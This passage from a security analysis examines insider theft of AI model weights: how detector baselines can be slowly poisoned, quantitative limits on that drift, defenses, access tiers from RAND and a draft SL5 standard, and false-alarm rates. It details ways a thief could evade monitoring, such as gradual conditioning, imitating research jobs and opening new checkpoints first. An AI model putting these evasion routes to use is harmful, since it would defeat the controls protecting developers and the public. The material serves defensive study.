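| Alfozan, alleged recorder in September 2026 | Employee account and offices, but not the executive room | Office cameras, logs of the internal AI agent | Staff found the recorder | About 2 from installation, or over 6 weeks from the first alleged questions about rooms |

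## When a baseline drifts slowly toward harmful behavior

Ding's first series of uploads lasted almost a year, long enough for a baseline with a 30-day window to replace all its data eleven times. If an insider keeps copying files undetected, the system gradually comes to treat the copying as normal. A company can't simply stop updating the baseline, because the updates also let the system adjust to legitimate changes in people's work.

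### Why the system has to relearn

Work at an AI developer changes quickly. Researchers change projects, people move between teams, and new models often have larger checkpoints. If the company opens a computing cluster that lets everyone run jobs three times as large, most researchers will soon exceed alert thresholds calculated the month before. Unless the system updates its baseline, it will raise alerts about nearly the whole research staff every day.

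Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, explain that many security detectors need periodic retraining for this reason, but that retraining can also turn a weak attack into a strong one. The current model helps determine which data the next model is trained on, so each small shift it accepts makes a slightly larger one acceptable next time. They considered retraining such models securely an unsolved problem.

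### How far the alert line can move

The running mean from the earlier examples can also be written as

*m*(*t*) = *m*(*t* − 1) + *a* × (*x*(*t*) − *m*(*t* − 1))

where *m*(*t*) is the mean after day *t* and *x*(*t*) is that day's total. Let *a* be 1/30, so each new day closes a thirtieth of the gap between the old mean and the new total. The small-model researcher from those examples reads 50 gigabytes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so her alert line starts at 80 gigabytes.

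A defender can measure the exposure by assuming the worst case, in which the daily total always equals the alert line. Each day's total is then 30 gigabytes above the mean and raises both the mean and the alert line by 1 gigabyte. After 450 days the mean has risen from 50 gigabytes to 500 without an alert.

The alert line rises faster if the system also recalculates the standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is always 20% of the mean. The alert line is then 1.6 times the mean, and each day of activity at that level raises the mean by 0.6/30, or 2%. At that rate, the mean doubles in 35 days and grows tenfold in about 116.

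These figures are upper limits, because real daily totals vary and a person who doesn't know the alert threshold would probably exceed it at some point. But honest work can increase in much the same way, for example when a small experiment succeeds and the team scales it up over several months.

A longer memory slows the drift. If *a* is 1/90, the mean in the fixed-spread example rises by a third of a gigabyte a day, and the tenfold increase takes 1,350 days. But the system also takes longer to adjust to a legitimate change. After a researcher settles at a new level, the mean takes about 62 days to move halfway there, compared with about 20 days when *a* is 1/30.

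### A formal limit on the drift

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) proved how far an attacker can move a simple detector of this kind. The detector treats each observation as a point in space, averages the normal points to find a center, and flags anything farther from the center than a fixed radius. With a single measurement, such as gigabytes per day, it works much like the running-mean example but also flags unusually low values.

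The proof rests on several assumptions. The center starts out as the average of *n* harmless points, and the detector learns only from points it doesn't flag. The attacker knows how the detector works and what data it has learned from, and can add new points but not change old ones. The worst case is again a series of points on the very edge of the accepted region, all in the same direction. If *D* is the distance the center has moved, measured in radii, and *i* is the number of points the attacker has added, the results are:

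| Situation | Limit on the shift |
|---|---|
| Old data fades at a constant rate, and the attacker supplies all new data | *D* = *i*/*n* |
| The detector never forgets anything, and the attacker supplies all new data | *D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*) |
| Old data fades, but the attacker supplies only a share *v* of new data | Expected *D* ≤ *v*/(1 − *v*), however long the attack lasts |

In the running-mean example, *n* is 30 and the radius is 30 gigabytes. A shift of 450 gigabytes is 15 radii, so the first formula gives 15 × 30 = 450 days, as before.

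Under the second formula, if the detector started with 30 harmless days and never dropped old days from the mean, the same shift would take at least 98 million days. But doubling the mean would take 129 days instead of 50, so keeping every day gives much less protection against a modest increase. It also makes the detector slow to adapt. After three years, a new day would count for less than a thousandth of the mean, and a legitimate change of project might take years to look normal. Kloft and Laskov conclude that keeping all past data defeats the purpose of an adaptive detector.

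The third formula matters most for UEBA. An employee supplies all the data for their own baseline, so *v* is 1 and the formula sets no limit on how far the center can move. In a team of ten whose members are weighted equally, one person supplies a tenth of the data and can move the center by only about 0.11 radii on average. The research team in the earlier example reads 120 gigabytes a day per person with a standard deviation of 40, which makes the radius 120 gigabytes. One insider could raise that team's mean by about 13 gigabytes if the colleagues' behavior didn't change. This protection is weaker if the system weights each logged event equally instead of each person, because a very active account then supplies much more than a tenth of the data.

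Kloft and Laskov deliberately kept the radius fixed. They warn that if a detector relearns its radius, an attacker can shift the radius too. The 116-day example shows how much difference this can make.

They tested the third formula on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, together with 20 known exploits. Depending on the exploit, an attacker would have had to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to make the detector accept it as normal. For the exploit that required the most traffic, the formula predicted 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% and succeeded at 16%.

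The same paper proposes a safeguard that stops the system from relearning when the false alarm rate passes a limit, which was 0.5% in the paper's tests. False alarms increase as the center moves away from harmless data, because more harmless points fall outside the radius. The safeguard works for traffic from many users, but it would do little for an alarm triggered only by high totals from one employee. Raising that employee's alert threshold produces fewer false alarms, so the safeguard would never activate.

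### Using medians instead of means

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies gradual poisoning of a detector and presents a defense. The detector looked for sudden floods of traffic on Abilene, a large network connecting American research institutions. Every week it learned from the previous week's traffic, after discarding anything it had flagged. It used principal components analysis to find the main patterns in how traffic on the different links varied, and treated those patterns as normal.

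An attacker planning a flood could send extra traffic along the same route beforehand, so that large swings there looked ordinary to the detector. Without this preparation, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When the attacker could see the traffic on only one link and added enough to raise average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%.

A slower attack worked even better. In a simulation lasting several weeks, an attacker who raised average traffic by 5% a week brought the miss rate to 50% after three weeks. Discarding flagged data barely helped, because at this pace the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic.

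The defense replaces means and standard deviations, which a few extreme values can distort, with measures based on medians. The spread becomes the median absolute deviation, which for values *r*₁, ..., *r*ₙ is

1.486 × median of |*r*ᵢ − median(*r*)|

Multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1.486 makes it match the standard deviation when the data follows a bell curve. In the earlier example, a single 600-gigabyte day raised the small-model researcher's alert line from 80 gigabytes to about 627. An alert line based on the median and the median absolute deviation starts at 95 gigabytes, and the same day moves it to 86.

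Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the median-based detector, while moderate poisoning brought the original detector close to random guessing. Without poisoning, the two detectors performed almost equally well.

Medians limit the effect of extreme values only while those values are a minority, so an attacker who controls at least half the data can move a median anywhere. An insider controls all the data in their own baseline. If their activity rises slightly every day, no day is extreme, and the median rises too. Medians therefore suit peer-group baselines and prevent one enormous day from resetting a personal baseline, but they cannot stop a personal baseline from drifting slowly.

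The tests also showed that harmful drift is hard to recognize. The team had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much from week to week that the original detector didn't work consistently, so they had to simulate steadier traffic for the tests that lasted several weeks. They explain that a detector cannot distinguish harmless drift from deliberate poisoning in real data.

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested poisoning against autoencoders that monitor industrial control systems and retrain as they run. They found these detectors more robust than those in other fields. The result probably doesn't apply to detectors that monitor researchers, because industrial equipment tends to repeat the same cycles within physical limits, while a researcher's work may change completely from one quarter to the next.

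### Attack events in Facade's training data

Facade can drift in two ways. Its neural networks may learn from logs that contain undetected thefts, and its descriptions of people and files change as new activity arrives.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the first by copying the events from Google's two-week exercise into the training data and labeling them as normal. With up to four copies of each event, analysts could still find some of the attack by auditing 1 event in 100,000, or about 270 events a day at Google's volume. With 16 copies, they had to audit 1 in 10,000, or about 2,700 a day. With 256 copies, the ranking was worse than picking events at random.

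Even 256 copies of each of the 980 recorded events would make up only about 0.0025% of the 10 billion events in a year of training data. Randomly mislabeled events, by contrast, did not clearly harm Facade until they reached about 1%. The copied events do far more damage per event because they all involve the same few combinations of people and resources.

In the earlier lift example, salespeople opened the experiment notes twice, which gave a lift of 0.1. Adding four copies of those two events to the training data raises the lift to 0.46, which is still low enough to count as unusual. Adding 256 copies raises it to 3.5, so the detector would rank a salesperson opening the notes as more normal than most activity.

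The test was meant to show how much past abuse in the logs Facade can tolerate. It didn't involve an employee whose behavior changed over time. An employee would also struggle to produce so many copies quickly, because Facade records a person's access to a given file at most once in each two-hour period.

The second kind of drift can happen without retraining the model. Facade represents a file by the people who have opened it, so when someone outside that group keeps opening the file, they become part of the representation and their later visits score lower. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the first visit still scores high. The company therefore has a chance to detect the person at that point, but only if the visit ranks high enough for an analyst to see it.

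Retraining less often would reduce the first risk, and Facade seems to tolerate this well. The team compared models whose training data ended immediately before the exercise, or 90, 180 or 365 days earlier. The newer models did slightly better when analysts audited between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 events. At the stricter settings Google uses, the models performed about equally well, even though Google's teams and projects had changed a great deal in that year.

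A company with a similar system could therefore keep one trained model for months and check new logs for signs of abuse before training on them. But keeping an old model doesn't freeze the baseline, because the information Facade receives about employees and files keeps changing. The evidence also comes from a single exercise.

### Whether insiders have done this deliberately

No insider is known to have changed their behavior gradually to train a UEBA baseline. All the poisoning results come from researchers attacking their own detectors or simulations. In 2011, Huang and colleagues listed insiders who manipulate a system's harmless training data as a subject for future work.

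None of the known cases at AI developers fits this pattern. Prosecutors didn't accuse Ding of trying to influence what Google's software classified as normal, and xAI alleges copying on a single day.

The absence of cases is weak evidence that insiders don't deliberately condition the detector. An insider who succeeded would have raised no alert, and investigators who found the theft later might see only a gradual increase in activity that looked like a growing workload. But conditioning takes patience and some knowledge of the detector, and the known thieves often stole without needing either.

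A system that relearns from a thief's daily copying will come to classify the copying as normal, even if the thief has never heard of UEBA. Companies therefore have a reason to limit drift whether or not anyone is causing it on purpose.

### Defenses and their costs

The company saves a copy of each baseline as a frozen reference, perhaps every quarter, and compares current behavior with it. In the worst-case example, a total that follows the moving alert line would exceed the original 80-gigabyte line on the second day. But after a few months, a daily alarm based on old baselines would also flag most people whose work had grown.

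A less sensitive check compares only the current and frozen means. If the system relearns the spread, the current mean is double the frozen one by day 35. A legitimate new project can also double the mean, so someone has to ask the researcher's manager or check project assignments. The check is also slow. By day 35, the researcher in the example has read about 2,250 gigabytes more than usual, nearly four times the size of a 600-gigabyte checkpoint. If the theft began before the company saved the reference, the reference already includes the harmful behavior.

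*Cumulative-sum tests.* These add up small deviations that would be unremarkable individually. The total after day *t* is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m*(*t* − 1) − *k*)

where *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Nobody can push a running mean upward without staying above it most of the time, and the test measures exactly that. With a fixed spread of 10 gigabytes, a common choice would be an allowance of 5 and an alert when *S* reaches 50. The worst-case researcher, who is 30 gigabytes above the mean every day, triggers it on the second day. Anyone whose drift stays within the allowance can raise the mean by only about a sixth of a gigabyte a day.

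| How the system updates | Days until the mean could double | Days until it could reach 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Running mean, spread relearned as 20% of the mean | 35 | 116 |
| Running mean, fixed spread | 50 | 450 |
| Running mean, fixed spread, cumulative-sum test | About 290 | About 2,690 |
| Fixed spread, never forgets | At least 129 | At least 98 million |

If harmless totals followed a bell curve, the test would falsely flag each employee about once in 940 days, or roughly two people a day in a workforce of 2,000. Legitimate project changes would cause more false alerts. A researcher whose reading goes from 50 to 75 gigabytes a day never crosses the ordinary alert threshold, but sets off the cumulative test on the third day. If each of the 2,000 employees started two such projects a year, the company would get about 16 extra alerts per working day, more than three times an audit budget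 of five a day.

*Trimmed updates* limit how much any one day can change the baseline. If the system counts each day as at most 20 gigabytes above the mean, the tenfold increase takes 675 days instead of 450. A stricter version excludes flagged days from the baseline. That stops a single huge transfer from raising the alert line, but a researcher who moves to a team that reads 600 gigabytes a day will trigger an alert every day until somebody resets the baseline by hand.

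Defenders can also test training data before using it. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* reports that malicious messages making up 1% of a spam filter's training data raised its false positive rate to 40%. Huang and colleagues describe a defense that trains the filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if it makes the filter less accurate on emails whose correct labels are known. This defense rejected every malicious message in the same kind of attack. An AI developer would have trouble copying the method because it has plenty of records of harmless activity but almost none of confirmed theft to test against.

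Peer comparison measures each person against their team's baseline, which is harder for one person to move than their own and adjusts to many legitimate changes. If a new cluster leads everyone to read three times as much, the team's mean rises, but someone who triples their reading alone still stands out. Small teams get less protection. In a group of three, one person supplies a third of the data and can move the mean by half a radius. Peer comparison also doesn't catch growth that stays below the team's alert line.

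*Lifetime totals.* All the other defenses measure a rate, but a thief who wants one checkpoint needs only a fixed amount of data. If the company froze the alert line at 80 gigabytes a day, someone who normally reads 50 could still read an extra 30 each day, which adds up to 600 gigabytes in 20 days. With the drifting line and a fixed spread, the same theft would take 16 days, so stopping the drift delays it by only four days.

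A company could catch gradual copying that a drifting baseline misses by keeping a total, never reset, of how much each person has copied to places it doesn't control, such as personal cloud accounts. It would then review anyone whose total passes a limit. If Google had kept such a count for Ding, who uploaded about three files a day on average, the count would have passed 100 files in about five weeks.

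The company must store these totals for years, and honest employees' totals only go up, so analysts need a way to record what they have already checked. The limit works best for transfers that hardly anyone needs to make, and works badly for reading checkpoints inside the company, because a researcher who tests large models may exceed any useful limit in the first week.

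## When handling model weights is part of the job

Some employees of an AI developer have to load, copy and change model weights to do their jobs, so a researcher who exceeds a limit on reading them in the first week has usually done nothing wrong. A thief among these employees can run the same commands on the same files, and the logs of the theft may look almost the same as logs of ordinary work.

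### Ordinary work with weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, lists four kinds of work that need direct access to weights: training, running the model, fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) and mechanistic interpretability (studying how the numbers inside a model produce its answers). RAND also mentions debugging, setting up new data centers and duplicating a model that customers are using.

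A thief could imitate the traces that any of these tasks would typically leave:

| Honest task | What it leaves in the logs | How a thief could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a model | A job reads a whole checkpoint and writes a small file of results | Read a checkpoint under the pretext of testing it |
| Fine-tuning | A job reads a checkpoint and writes a new one of about the same size | Write a second copy under a new name |
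| Interpretability research | Many reads by code that changes often, sometimes with large outputs | Hide weights among the saved results |
| Debugging | Someone opens several checkpoints at short notice, perhaps at night | Collect checkpoints at night |
| Copying between clusters | A whole checkpoint moves to another machine | Move a copy to the machine with the weakest monitoring |

RAND points out that popular debugging and interpretability tools give users the full weights, even though a researcher may want to look at only a small part of the model.

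No leading developer appears to have published how many people can read its weights, but RAND's recommendations give some idea of scale. At RAND's second security level, which isn't meant to stop insiders, the whole team developing a model may have access. The third level is meant to stop them, and there RAND would let at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network and at most 20 make copies.

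### A ceiling on recall

Facade's main blind spot is access that fits a person's own work. Kantchelian and colleagues write that Google relies on other defenses for such access, but they don't name them.

A better scoring formula would not remove this blind spot. Let *b* be anything the logs can record about a person's day, and suppose that no *b* is more than *L* times likelier from a thief than from an honest researcher. Every detector, however it works, flags some behaviors and ignores the rest. Adding up the probabilities of the flagged behaviors gives

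recall = Σ *P*(*b* | thief) ≤ *L* × Σ *P*(*b* | honest) = *L* × false positive rate

If *L* is 20 and the false positive rate is 0.01%, recall is at most 0.2%, so the detector would flag at most one in 500 days of theft. To flag half of them at that false positive rate, it would need some behavior that is at least 5,000 times as likely from a thief as from an honest employee.

The value of 20 is illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured the ratio for researchers who copy checkpoints from their own projects. Google's exercise gives a figure for an easier case, where volunteers searched outside their own field. Analysts using Facade reached at least 150 times as many attackers as they would have by random selection, so in that small sample, some behavior was at least 150 times as likely among the volunteers as among other employees.

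The same ratio limits precision. The earlier invented example had 20,000 harmless person-days for every harmful one. If *L* were 20, even the most suspicious behavior would come from about 1,000 honest researchers for every thief.

Several weak signals can combine into strong evidence. If two independent signals each have a likelihood ratio of 20, their combined ratio is 400, and a third such signal would raise it to 8,000. But the signals in these logs are rarely independent. A deadline can make an honest researcher work late, read more checkpoints and use an unfamiliar cluster in the same week. Multiplying the three ratios would badly overstate the evidence against that person.

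### Checkpoints that nobody has opened yet

Facade does not score the first person who opens a new file. This hardly matters for most documents, since that person is probably the author. But training runs constantly save new checkpoints, and the first person to read one could be stealing it.

Kantchelian and colleagues don't discuss this case, but Facade's design suggests that an insider who opens each new checkpoint as soon as the training run saves it would look like a regular user on later visits. If each checkpoint has its own identifier, its list of past users would contain only the insider. An earlier read by an automated test might not prevent this, because Facade builds its histories from human users.

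A developer could close this gap by giving all checkpoints from a training run one shared identifier. The system would then compare anyone accessing a new checkpoint with the people who used the earlier ones. An employee from an unrelated team would get a high score on the first access attempt, while project members would still get low scores.

### Signals that could separate theft from research

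Where someone sends a copy of the weights is probably more useful for detecting theft than the fact that they read them. Researchers move checkpoints between the company's own clusters for many reasons, but few need to send one anywhere else. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that restricting outbound data from the systems that hold its weights had forced it to learn how data normally leaves them, which helped with detection. At its fourth security level, RAND recommends that every communication match one of a small set of well-understood uses, with an alert for anything else.

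Neither source gives error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An unusual destination appears in the logs only once the copy is leaving, so the alert has to trigger a block before the transfer finishes. Limits on network speed are a useful complement, in part because they allow more time for this. A thief can also start with an ordinary internal copy to a less closely monitored machine.

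Companies can also ask employees why they need access to weights. At Anthropic, an employee has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval to receive temporary access. A detector could compare the written justification with what the employee then does, but a thief with a genuine project can give a true justification. Anthropic's description gives no figures for how many requests approvers refuse.

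A mismatch between the approved task and the actual job would be stronger evidence. Suppose a researcher has a ticket to evaluate one 600-gigabyte checkpoint. The job should read 600 gigabytes and write perhaps a few megabytes of results. If it writes another 600 gigabytes, it has probably copied the model. This check doesn't work for fine-tuning, which produces a full-size checkpoint anyway. There seems to be no published figure for how often legitimate jobs at AI developers depart from their tickets, but it may be often, because research plans change quickly.

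*Timing relative to resignation.* A company could closely review each departing employee's last 30 days. If 15% of staff leave each year, about 1.2% of honest person-days fall in that period. If half of all theft days did too, a theft day would be about 40 times as likely as an honest day to fall in it. That would be a useful signal, but the one-half is invented, and little public evidence exists for a better estimate. Ding uploaded files 24 days before he resigned, but his main series of uploads had ended more than seven months earlier. The company also doesn't know that someone's last 30 days have begun until that person gives notice, and they may have already taken the weights by then.

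Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that logs don't record. According to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior or a change in behavior before the arrest. That figure resembles recall, but it comes without a false positive rate. Plenty of honest employees also worry their colleagues at some point, and people may remember warning signs more readily after an arrest. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce guidance from the US standards agency NIST that recommends using personnel records to help detect insider threats but warns of significant privacy concerns.

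Decoy files could have the highest ratio. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use, and setting an alert for anyone opening the copy. Anthropic (2026) lists fake model weights among the security measures it was planning in October 2024, and its 2025 report lists decoys as part of its monitoring.

If a tenth of thieves open the decoy, and an honest employee does so on one person-day in 100,000, the likelihood ratio is 10,000. But recall is only 10%, and it may be close to zero for insiders who already have permission to read the real weights, because they have no need to explore badly secured servers. Decoys are therefore better suited to catching intruders and employees who go looking for weights they can't normally reach. RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective, and neither RAND nor Anthropic reports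 a trial that would settle whether they work.

### Fewer people and fewer ways to copy

A company can also change the work itself so that theft is harder to disguise. The simplest change is to give fewer people access. Suppose analysts can investigate five people a day and choose all of them from the staff who can reach the weights. The false positive rate they can afford then depends on the size of that group:

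| People with access | Share investigated each day | Highest possible recall if *L* is 20 | *L* needed for 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 5% | 200 |
| 500 | 1% | 20% | 50 |
| 100 | 5% | 100% | 10 |
| 20 | 25% | 100% | 2 |

A ceiling of 100% only means that the formula no longer rules out success, and actual recall could be much lower. With 20 people, the analysts could review everyone once every four working days without any anomaly score. RAND recommends manually checking a sample of sensitive interactions alongside automated detection.

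The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the model through software that never gives them the weights.

For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions. One accepts inputs in the model's internal format and returns the results from its last layer. The other accepts corrections to those results and calculates the corresponding corrections to the inputs. These functions could let trusted researchers run training experiments without holding a copy of the weights. Security staff would have to review such functions carefully, because RAND warns that a function returning just one weight at a time would let a patient user collect all of them, and that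 a user who can freely choose how the system measures the model's errors can also extract the weights.

For work that doesn't fit such functions, RAND allows arbitrary code in an environment that tightly limits output, or on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Up to 100 people could use the output-limited environment.

These designs raise *L* by making honest behavior more uniform. The baseline describes one narrow activity instead of everything a researcher does at work. On an ordinary research cluster, reading a whole checkpoint can have many innocent explanations. But if researchers can reach the weights only through a function that normally receives a few thousand calls per experiment, ten million calls from one account are hard to explain.

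Central storage has a similar effect on copying. RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of managed locations. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. Any copy without a matching approval is then suspicious, and finding it takes an inventory rather than a behavioral baseline. The approvers also know things an outside analyst doesn't, such as whether the project needs a second copy. But they may start approving requests out of habit, or may be part of the theft themselves.

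The strictest designs remove human access to the weights. At its fifth level, RAND describes hardware that stores the weights and supports fine-tuning and ordinary use, but cannot output the weights. In 2024, RAND thought the industry still had to develop such devices. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still discusses what hardware-enforced protection for weights could provide.

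Misuse through an interface can still be serious, but a company can stop it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, so they had no model to run after that. Monitoring doesn't seem to have found this case, but the late discovery was much less harmful than it would have been after a theft of weights.

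### Staff tiers in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues apply many of these ideas at the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. Their draft proposal, dated March 2026, comes from a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the contributors, though the acknowledgments don't imply that they endorse it. The proposal doesn't describe what any company does now.

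The draft puts systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. It allows only tested and cryptographically signed code to run there and bans interactive coding. Someone typing commands at a checkpoint would therefore be breaking a rule, so detecting it would not require a behavioral baseline.

Enclaves would slow research. Interpretability researchers often try an idea, look at the result and change the code a minute later, but inside an enclave each new version would need testing and a signature.

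The draft also assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on access to protected models and critical systems:

| Level | Vetting | Main obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed background disclosure form | Standard confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Acknowledgment of two-person approval, notice of travel |
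| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Special rules for weight custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring increases with the level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the bottom to intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems at the top. This spends the audit budget where an undetected theft would do the most damage. When an operation on protected weights needs two approvals, at least one SenL-5 custodian must be involved. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be there at all times.

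The draft calls for repeat vetting every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND recommended extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights, even at a security level two steps lower. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies are limited in how much vetting they can do. They leave open whether governments would have to help, and present two-person approval partly as a way to compensate for this limit.

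### Which insiders developers plan for

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders it did not plan to stop. The ASL-3 security standard it activated in May 2025 covered "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones and those working for a government.

"Basic" and "sophisticated" describe an insider's access, not skill. Anthropic defined a basic insider as one without persistent or temporary access to systems that process weights, and a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access or can request temporary access. A new researcher with no knowledge of security would therefore count as sophisticated if the job let them request access to a checkpoint. The standard thus excluded the people whose thefts are hardest to distinguish from research. Anthropic still applied two-person approval and monitoring to them, but didn't count on those measures to stop them.

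The exclusion had recently become broader. Anthropic's policy history shows that before May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insider threats.

Critics have also questioned who counts as an insider. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word plainly means Anthropic's employees or at most its contractors. On that reading, the exclusion doesn't cover staff at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and ASL-3 would have to protect against them. The dispute matters for behavior analytics because a developer has personnel records and a work history for its own researchers, but probably not for a cloud provider's technicians.

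Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, introduced published safety goals and regular risk reports, and Anthropic had updated it three more times by the end of May. The 2025 definitions are good evidence of what Anthropic designed ASL-3 to resist, but they may not describe the company's current protections.

Anthropic withholds some details of those protections from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to keep them from attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version, which may be good for internal accountability but doesn't hide those details from an insider. RAND, by contrast, recommends at its fourth level that most employees be unable to see several of the monitoring systems.

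OpenAI and Google have said less about this problem. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it was continuing to invest in safeguards against insiders. OpenAI also said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. The statement is three years old, and OpenAI didn't specify in it which insiders the safeguards should stop.

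Outsiders also cannot judge the defenses that Google, which owns Google DeepMind, uses against job-related theft, because Google has not named them. Secrecy has a security benefit here, so the lack of detail is only weak evidence that the defenses are poor.

### Research ideas

A research idea, such as a better training method, may lack the size and location that weights have. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, points out that a company can gather weights on secured servers, while some ideas can leave in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

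A page of notes is too small for limits on data volume to matter, and a conversation over dinner leaves no log entry. Behavior analytics can help only earlier, while someone is still collecting material.

The main defense Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that people see only what they need. This reduces how much any one person can give away. It should also improve detection, because honest employees would rarely open files from another compartment, so anyone who did would stand out. At the higher levels of protection, the burdens include isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

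A researcher who developed the idea doesn't need to collect anything and can explain it to a competitor from memory.

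## False alarms about people who are allowed access

Nearly everyone who handles model weights at an AI developer is honest, so nearly every alert about them will be false, even if the detector is very accurate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) works out this effect for computer break-ins.

He starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. The same calculation gives the precision of a theft alarm:

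precision = (share of thefts × recall) / (share of thefts × recall + share of harmless activity × false positive rate)

Axelsson considers a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless events, at most 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expects that everyone will end up ignoring them.

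### One thief among 4,000 employees

Suppose an AI developer has 4,000 employees, one of whom steals something each year, and its detector scores every employee every day, producing 1.46 million scores a year. A false positive rate of 1% per person per day produces 14,600 false alerts a year, or 40 a day. A rate of 0.01% produces 146 a year, or one every two and a half days.

A recall of 25% is a reasonable guess for the lower rate, since Google's analysts found about a quarter of the staged attackers with ten audits a day. The company would then catch one thief every four years and raise 584 false alerts in that time, so about one alert in 600 would be real.

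The result depends on the number of thieves and the recall, and the company knows neither. The table shows how many alerts there would be for each real one at a false positive rate of 0.01%, if each detected thief triggers one alert.

| Thieves | 25% recall | 50% recall | 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 5,800 | 2,900 | 1,500 |
| One a year | 590 | 290 | 150 |
| Five a year | 120 | 60 | 30 |

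At a false positive rate of 0.01%, 29 out of 30 alerts are about honest people, even if there are five thieves a year and the detector catches them all. With one thief a year and 25% recall, the detector could raise only one false alert every four years if half its alerts are to be real. That requires a false positive rate almost 600 times lower than 0.01%.

A false positive rate also means little without its unit. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company that logs 10 million events a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% per event would produce 10,000 false alerts a day, which analysts would soon ignore. If 4,000 employees each generate 500 events a day, a rate of 0.01% per event produces 200 false alerts a day, while the same rate per person produces fewer than one.

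### Why authorized access is hard to clear

Alerts about authorized users are harder to judge than alerts about malware. An analyst who finds malware on a laptop can be fairly sure that something is wrong, because the program should not be there. But if a researcher copies a checkpoint at midnight, with permission and without breaking any rule, the analyst has to find out why she did it to know whether anything is wrong.

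Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that monitor companies' alerts. The title comes from a lead analyst's estimate of how many alarms were false. But Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of these to "benign triggers", alarms that correctly matched their condition but were set off by activity with a legitimate business reason. In one case, analysts spent time on heavy traffic from a client to another company before learning that the client had just bought that company. Another team puzzled over strange network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

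Alerts about researchers with access to weights will also mostly be benign triggers. A midnight copy, for example, is unusual for that person but has a work reason.

According to Kantchelian and colleagues, an analyst judging a single view of a sensitive file needs to know the employee's role, team and projects, and whether the employee or the team has worked with the file's owners. For a checkpoint, the analyst may also need to know whether the experiment required that version of the model and whether the job should have written a second copy. Often only the employee's manager or another specialist can answer these questions.

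Asking people about an alert carries risks. A manager may warn the employee, think less of an employee who did nothing wrong, or be involved in the theft. In a narrow research field, the specialist best qualified to judge the activity may be the suspect's closest collaborator. A suspect who is asked directly will nearly always give a work-related reason, and the investigator may accept it, as Google's apparently did with Ding.

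Analysts also have trouble explaining their verdicts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases built from its real alarms. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain well.

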